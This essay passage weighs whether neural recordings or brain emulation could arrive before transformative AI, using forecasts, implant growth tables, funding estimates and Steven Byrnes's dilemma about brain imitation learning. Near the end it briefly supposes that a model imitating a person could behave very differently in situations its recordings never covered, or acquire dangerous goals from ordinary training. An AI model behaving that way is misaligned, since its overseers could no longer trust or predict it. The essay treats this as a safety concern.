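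AI has clearly advanced faster on benchmarks than forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

People who follow the field closely have made the same mistake more recently. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

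Some forecasts have overestimated progress. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario expected AI to reliably complete real research tasks more than a hundred times longer than those it can now. Mowshowitz, by contrast, says the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI does on well-defined tests, and have sometimes overestimated how quickly that ability carries over into messy work. Transformative AI depends on the messy work, so the benchmark record is a good reason to make late forecasts earlier but a weaker reason to accept 2027.

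Neural data would have to be ready by 2027 or 2028 to arrive first on the shortest forecasts, and by the early 2030s on the middle ones. On the slower forecasts, mostly several years old, researchers would have until the late 2040s or beyond.

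## What could let neural data arrive first?

The number of neurons an implant records would have to grow about as fast as AI training compute for the larger data targets to come within reach by the 2030s. Without that growth, neural data could arrive first if brain research received far more money, if AI sped up neuroscience, if AI progress slowed, or if a useful model needs much less data than the larger targets assume.

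### Arrival dates at three growth rates

The table below starts from one implant with 1,000 channels at the beginning of 2027 and counts one neuron per channel. One person uses the implant for four hours a day for a year, or 1,460 hours, so

channels needed = neuron-hours in the target ÷ 1,460

The channel count doubles every 7.4 years with slow growth (the 2011 fit for electrodes), every 3.6 years with fast growth (the fastest electrode fit), and every 5.2 months with AI-like growth (the rate for training compute). The table holds each rate constant and leaves out physical limits. The dates show when the implant would be ready, and the recording would take another year. The last row, recording every neuron at once, is there for scale.

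| Target for one person | Channels needed | Doublings | Slow | Fast | AI-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust an existing AI model (100,000 neuron-hours) | 68 | 0 | now | now | now |
| As many numbers as a text dataset (56 million) | 38,000 | 5.3 | 2066 | 2046 | 2029 |
| Enough information to fix the wiring (470 billion) | 320 million | 18.3 | 2162 | 2093 | 2035 |
| Every neuron at once | 86 billion | 26.4 | 2222 | 2122 | 2038 |

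Going from 1,000 channels to 86 billion neurons is an 86-million-fold increase, or 26.4 doublings. To do that in ten years, the channel count would have to double every 4.5 months (120 ÷ 26.4), slightly faster than training compute. Neuralink's implant has had 1,024 electrodes since the company's first human operation in January 2024. If that number had doubled every 4.5 months, it would be about 200,000 by now.

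The AI-like dates in the bottom two rows would also require a new kind of recorder. Wires 10 micrometres wide leave room for about 2.7 million electrodes in a human brain, and AI-like growth would reach that limit by the end of 2031.

The date for reaching the text-sized target depends heavily on the growth rate. With fast growth, neural data would reach it in 2046, which is later than forecasts that put transformative AI in the 2020s or 2030s but earlier than some of the slower forecasts. Reaching it by 2035 would take a doubling every 18 months, while even imaging in animals has doubled only about every two years.

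Researchers could also record for longer instead of waiting for an implant with more channels. If one person used an implant for ten years instead of one, the text-sized target would require only a tenth as many channels. With slow growth, a suitable implant would be available about 25 years sooner, but recording would take nine years longer, so the full dataset would be ready around 2051 instead of 2067. This only works if the electrodes last ten years.

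Pooling recordings from many people would be faster still, though it can't show how one particular brain is wired. Neuralink's participants have together produced up to 51 million neuron-hours, which is nearly all of the text-sized target.

### Far more money

Spending on whole brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the sceptical 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition. The AI model Claude helped write the memo and drafted most of its appendices, so the figures are rough, but the gap between this and AI spending is so wide that precision hardly matters. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, or $30 million every six and a half hours. The BRAIN Initiative's entire remaining budget would cover about three days of that spending.

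The memo nevertheless predicts that a large investment would achieve little. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and they could not spend a billion dollars quickly. Hiring and training people and building laboratories take years, so the memo predicts almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

The most valuable research would study how neurons change as a brain learns, but almost nobody works on it, and it may need AI that is already close to AGI. Other projects could succeed and still be useless. For example, researchers might finish mapping the mouse brain and then discover that they had not measured the right proteins.

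The memo puts numbers on this by assuming that AGI comes first and that people then use it to build an emulation. It estimates how many months of that later work could be saved by research done beforehand:

| Years until AGI | Expected spending on emulation before AGI | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 1 | 0.3 |
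| 10 | $600 million | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column multiplies the time saved by the extra money's share of total spending. With ten years to go, $100 million is about 15 percent of the total, and 15 percent of two months is 0.3 months. An extra $1 billion would save about half a month.

These results depend almost entirely on the third column, which is a guess. The memo assumes that AGI would quickly redo most of what researchers had done before it, so earlier work can't save much time. That is plausible if AGI arrives first, but it doesn't show whether money could get an emulation built before AGI. According to the memo, hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but nobody is likely to spend that much before AGI.

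Schons is more hopeful that money would help, at least for small animals. He says a lack of funding is one of the main obstacles to emulating a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, along with a few missing technologies. His $100 million budget would let researchers replace piecemeal academic projects with a production line that records and scans many brains. That is little compared with AI spending, so a single wealthy donor could fund a test of his claim.

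Investors have less reason to pay for the later stages. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than AGI. Many neuroscientists remain sceptical after the Human Brain Project, and universities rarely reward such risky work. Workshop participants thought emulation would need a large organisation with shared goals, run more like an engineering project than ordinary research.

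More funding could increase the number of living people being recorded much sooner than it could improve their implants. If implanting and supporting one volunteer costs $100,000, which is only a guess, a billion dollars would pay for 10,000 people. With today's implants, they would produce 14.6 billion neuron-hours a year, nearly 300 times everything Neuralink has recorded so far. That data would be very useful for the shared core of a model, the part that needs the most data. Each person would still contribute only 1.46 million neuron-hours a year, so the wiring target would be no closer. The programme would also need many more eligible patients than current trials have found, or permission to implant healthy people.

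More money could also backfire. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic. He expects that people trying to emulate a brain would first figure out how it learns. Someone could then use that knowledge to build a brain-like AGI before the emulation was ready.

The 2026 memo estimates that this effect is tiny for a modest investment. Its guesses are that neuroscience speeds up AI progress by about 3 percent and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent of a year, or a little under a day.

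The memo and Byrnes could both be right, because the memo averages over ordinary research while Byrnes is worried about a programme that comes close to succeeding. A programme large enough to change which arrives first would be much more like the one that worries Byrnes. His objection applies less to training a model to imitate recordings, since that doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain learns.

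### AI that speeds up neuroscience

Robert McIntyre's hope of uploading a human within five years of 2023 depended on AI doing much of the scientific work. He wanted a pipeline in which software could adjust every step to reduce the final error. Networks with unlimited memory of earlier inputs would then capture how the brain changes over time.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, also relied on AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about his plan, quotes him as saying the plan might produce human uploads before 2040, or even sooner, "given unlimited funding".

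One participant in the dialogue ranked the parts of the plan by how soon AI could speed them up:

1. Turning images of brain tissue into wiring maps, which AI began to speed up substantially in 2017.
2. Modelling how activity flows through a known wiring map.
3. Aiming microscopes so that they collect more information from less light.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that slice and prepare tissue.
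5. Planning the factories that make this equipment, and keeping it all repaired.

The participant thought the last of these would require AI close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help. The participants concluded that the slowest parts would be building equipment, running experiments and working out what is missing from a model. If a simulated brain region behaves differently from a real one, the cause could be an error in the software, the scan or the experiment, or a biological process that nobody thought to include. AI could check the first three quickly. Recognising that something is missing takes much more judgement, and a wrong model with enough adjustable numbers can still fit the data very well.

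The group suggested speeding up this loop with lab-grown brain organoids. Researchers could film the activity of every neuron in an organoid, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the filmed activity. Nobody in the dialogue knew of a team trying this.

Scanning a brain may take less time than people assume. Logan Collins told the 2023 workshop that one X-ray beamline at a particle accelerator could image a whole human brain in about a year, though images sharp enough for tracing neurons might take longer. But X-rays can distinguish very few chemical labels, far fewer than visible light can, so the fastest scans may miss the most important information, such as which proteins are in neurons' membranes. One participant in the dialogue put the chance that labelling those proteins would block Dalrymple's plan at about 70 percent.

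Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Many steps involve handling tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast that can be done. Some of the work also takes years of practice to learn. An unexpected finding could add more work, for example if researchers discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few.

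A standard formula from computing shows why the slow steps matter so much. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If AI did 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole project would go 3.6 times faster, and if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the project would still go only five times faster. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, about 21 years away. In the instant case, the remaining fifth of the work would take about four years, until early 2031. That is earlier than some forecasts of transformative AI, but AI that could do most of neuroscience instantly would almost certainly be transformative already.

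The 2026 memo estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 |
| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and test the result | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo's very optimistic estimate is about six months, assuming roughly $10 billion of equipment and no failures, but it says the work could easily take more than a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. A more cautious project would also test the method on monkeys.

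These figures are rough, but the reasoning behind them is strong. If only AGI can make emulation fast, emulation will come after AGI. AI could help emulation arrive before AGI only if weaker systems removed most of the delays and companies took many more years to reach AGI. Automated proofreading shows that weaker AI can remove one large delay, but nobody has shown that it can remove most of them.

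Recording from living people also involves delays. A year of recordings from one volunteer takes at least a year to collect, and surgeons and regulators want to know whether an implant is safe after several years.

AI might help more by separating more neurons in the signals from existing electrodes. Today's implants yield roughly one neuron per electrode, but the 2013 physical analysis put the ceiling at about 100. Software that separated 38 per electrode would provide the 5.3 doublings needed to reach the text-sized target without a new implant. The real gain would be smaller, because neighbouring electrodes pick up many of the same neurons and some signals are too faint to separate from the noise. Still, software can improve much faster than surgery, so this is the most plausible way for AI to help recordings soon.

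### Slower AI

AI companies slowed down a little in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Also in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. He has asked for an extra year or two.

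A delay that short would add very little neural data. Two more years would let an implant record about 1.5 times as many neurons if growth is fast, and about 1.2 times as many if it is slow. A two-week pause would add less than 1 percent.

If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2031, neural data would reach the text-sized target 15 years later, even with fast growth. That gap is more than seven times the longest delay Amodei has asked for. The gap would be about 90 years for a complete recording of a human brain.

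Delaying AI by a year or two could matter more for low-fidelity emulation. Guesses from the 2024 workshop ranged from 2031 to 2044, and if the early ones are right, a short delay could determine whether emulation or AI comes first. But a general ban on training large models might stop this kind of emulation too, because both use the same chips and much the same methods.

A pause would be most useful if it began after AI could do most of the neuroscience but before anyone built a superintelligence. The gap would then be the 7 to 20 months in the memo's estimate, close to the delay Amodei wants. The difficulty would be keeping the pause in place. If it is equally likely to collapse in any month, the chance that it lasts long enough is

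e^(−time needed ÷ average length of the pause)

A pause that lasts two years on average has a 61 percent chance of being long enough if emulation takes 12 months, and a 43 percent chance if it takes 20. These odds apply only if governments or companies agree to a pause. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and a 10 percent chance that politics would then allow a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 percent. Both 10 percent figures are guesses, and people with more confidence in emulations would put the first much higher.

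The same reasoning explains why, according to the memo, speeding up emulation by a few days has little value. The speedup matters only if the pause would have collapsed during the days saved. If emulation takes 12 months, speed helps most when the pause also lasts 12 months on average. Even then, saving 0.3 months raises the chance of finishing in time by only about 0.9 percentage points.

### A lower target

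The table gives "now" for only one target, adjusting an existing AI model to one person. If that is enough, the neural data needed is already available. Some people in AI safety hope to go further and train a new model on neural data, which one of them calls brain imitation learning. Volunteers would wear devices that record what they do and have implants that record their brain activity. A network would learn to predict both, and could then run on its own predictions.

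Supporters of brain imitation learning think it could work before any other route to AGI, because copying a trained network is easier than training one from scratch. AI developers already do this to make smaller versions of large models, a method known as distillation. Here, the trained network would be the human brain.

In an online discussion, Byrnes answered this proposal with a dilemma. Suppose first that deep neural networks, the kind behind today's AI, can reach AGI if developers keep making them larger. Brain recordings might then reduce the training needed, but they are scarce and expensive, so engineers would just use the something like 100,000 years of YouTube videos that developers have. That is more than 17,000 times as many hours as Neuralink's participants have recorded.

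If deep networks can't reach AGI because they are the wrong kind of algorithm, training them to predict brain activity as well would not fix that. In this case too, brain data would not produce AGI first.

Byrnes also doubts that the result would count as an emulation. A memory that someone never recalls while wearing the implant may leave no trace in the recordings. Human motivation depends heavily on signals such as pain, hunger and hormones, which the brain processes in deep regions that are hard to record. A trustworthy person's emulation would be trustworthy because it was the same person, but an imitation might behave like the person in ordinary life and very differently in situations that the recordings never covered, such as finding itself running on a computer.

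The best reply to the second half of the dilemma is that copying a method can be easier than discovering it. A student who sees only the answers to long division problems may never work out the procedure, but could learn it quickly from the written steps. Text and video mostly show the results of the brain's processing, while neural recordings show some of the steps, so a network that never discovers human reasoning from text might still learn it from brain activity.

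This is a real gap in the argument, although today's recordings contain very few of the steps. An implant in the motor cortex records about a thousand neurons, mostly after the person has decided what to do. The reply also holds only if deep networks get stuck, but they have improved enormously since GPT-3, the language model that Byrnes used as an example.

If deep networks reach AGI by learning from text and video, as in the first half of the dilemma, people who want safer AI could still use brain data to make those networks reason and choose more like people. Byrnes shows that brain data probably won't be the cheapest way to make AI more capable, but it doesn't need to be for this purpose. Nor would it have to replace the other training data or produce AGI on its own. It would have to be ready when companies train their most powerful models, and collecting 100 hours of data from one implant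 takes 25 days.

Byrnes accepts that training a model to imitate people may be safer than training it purely by trial and error, and that training it to predict brain activity as well could make it safer still. He considers this argument much weaker than the one for a true emulation. The failed attempt to adjust language models with brain scans of people making moral decisions somewhat supports his caution.

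There is also a trade-off between needing less data and getting a safer model. The less a recording covers, the more of the model has to come from ordinary AI training, which could give it dangerous goals. A model could also imitate someone well for half a minute and then behave less and less like them, because it learns from new experience in a way that no person does.
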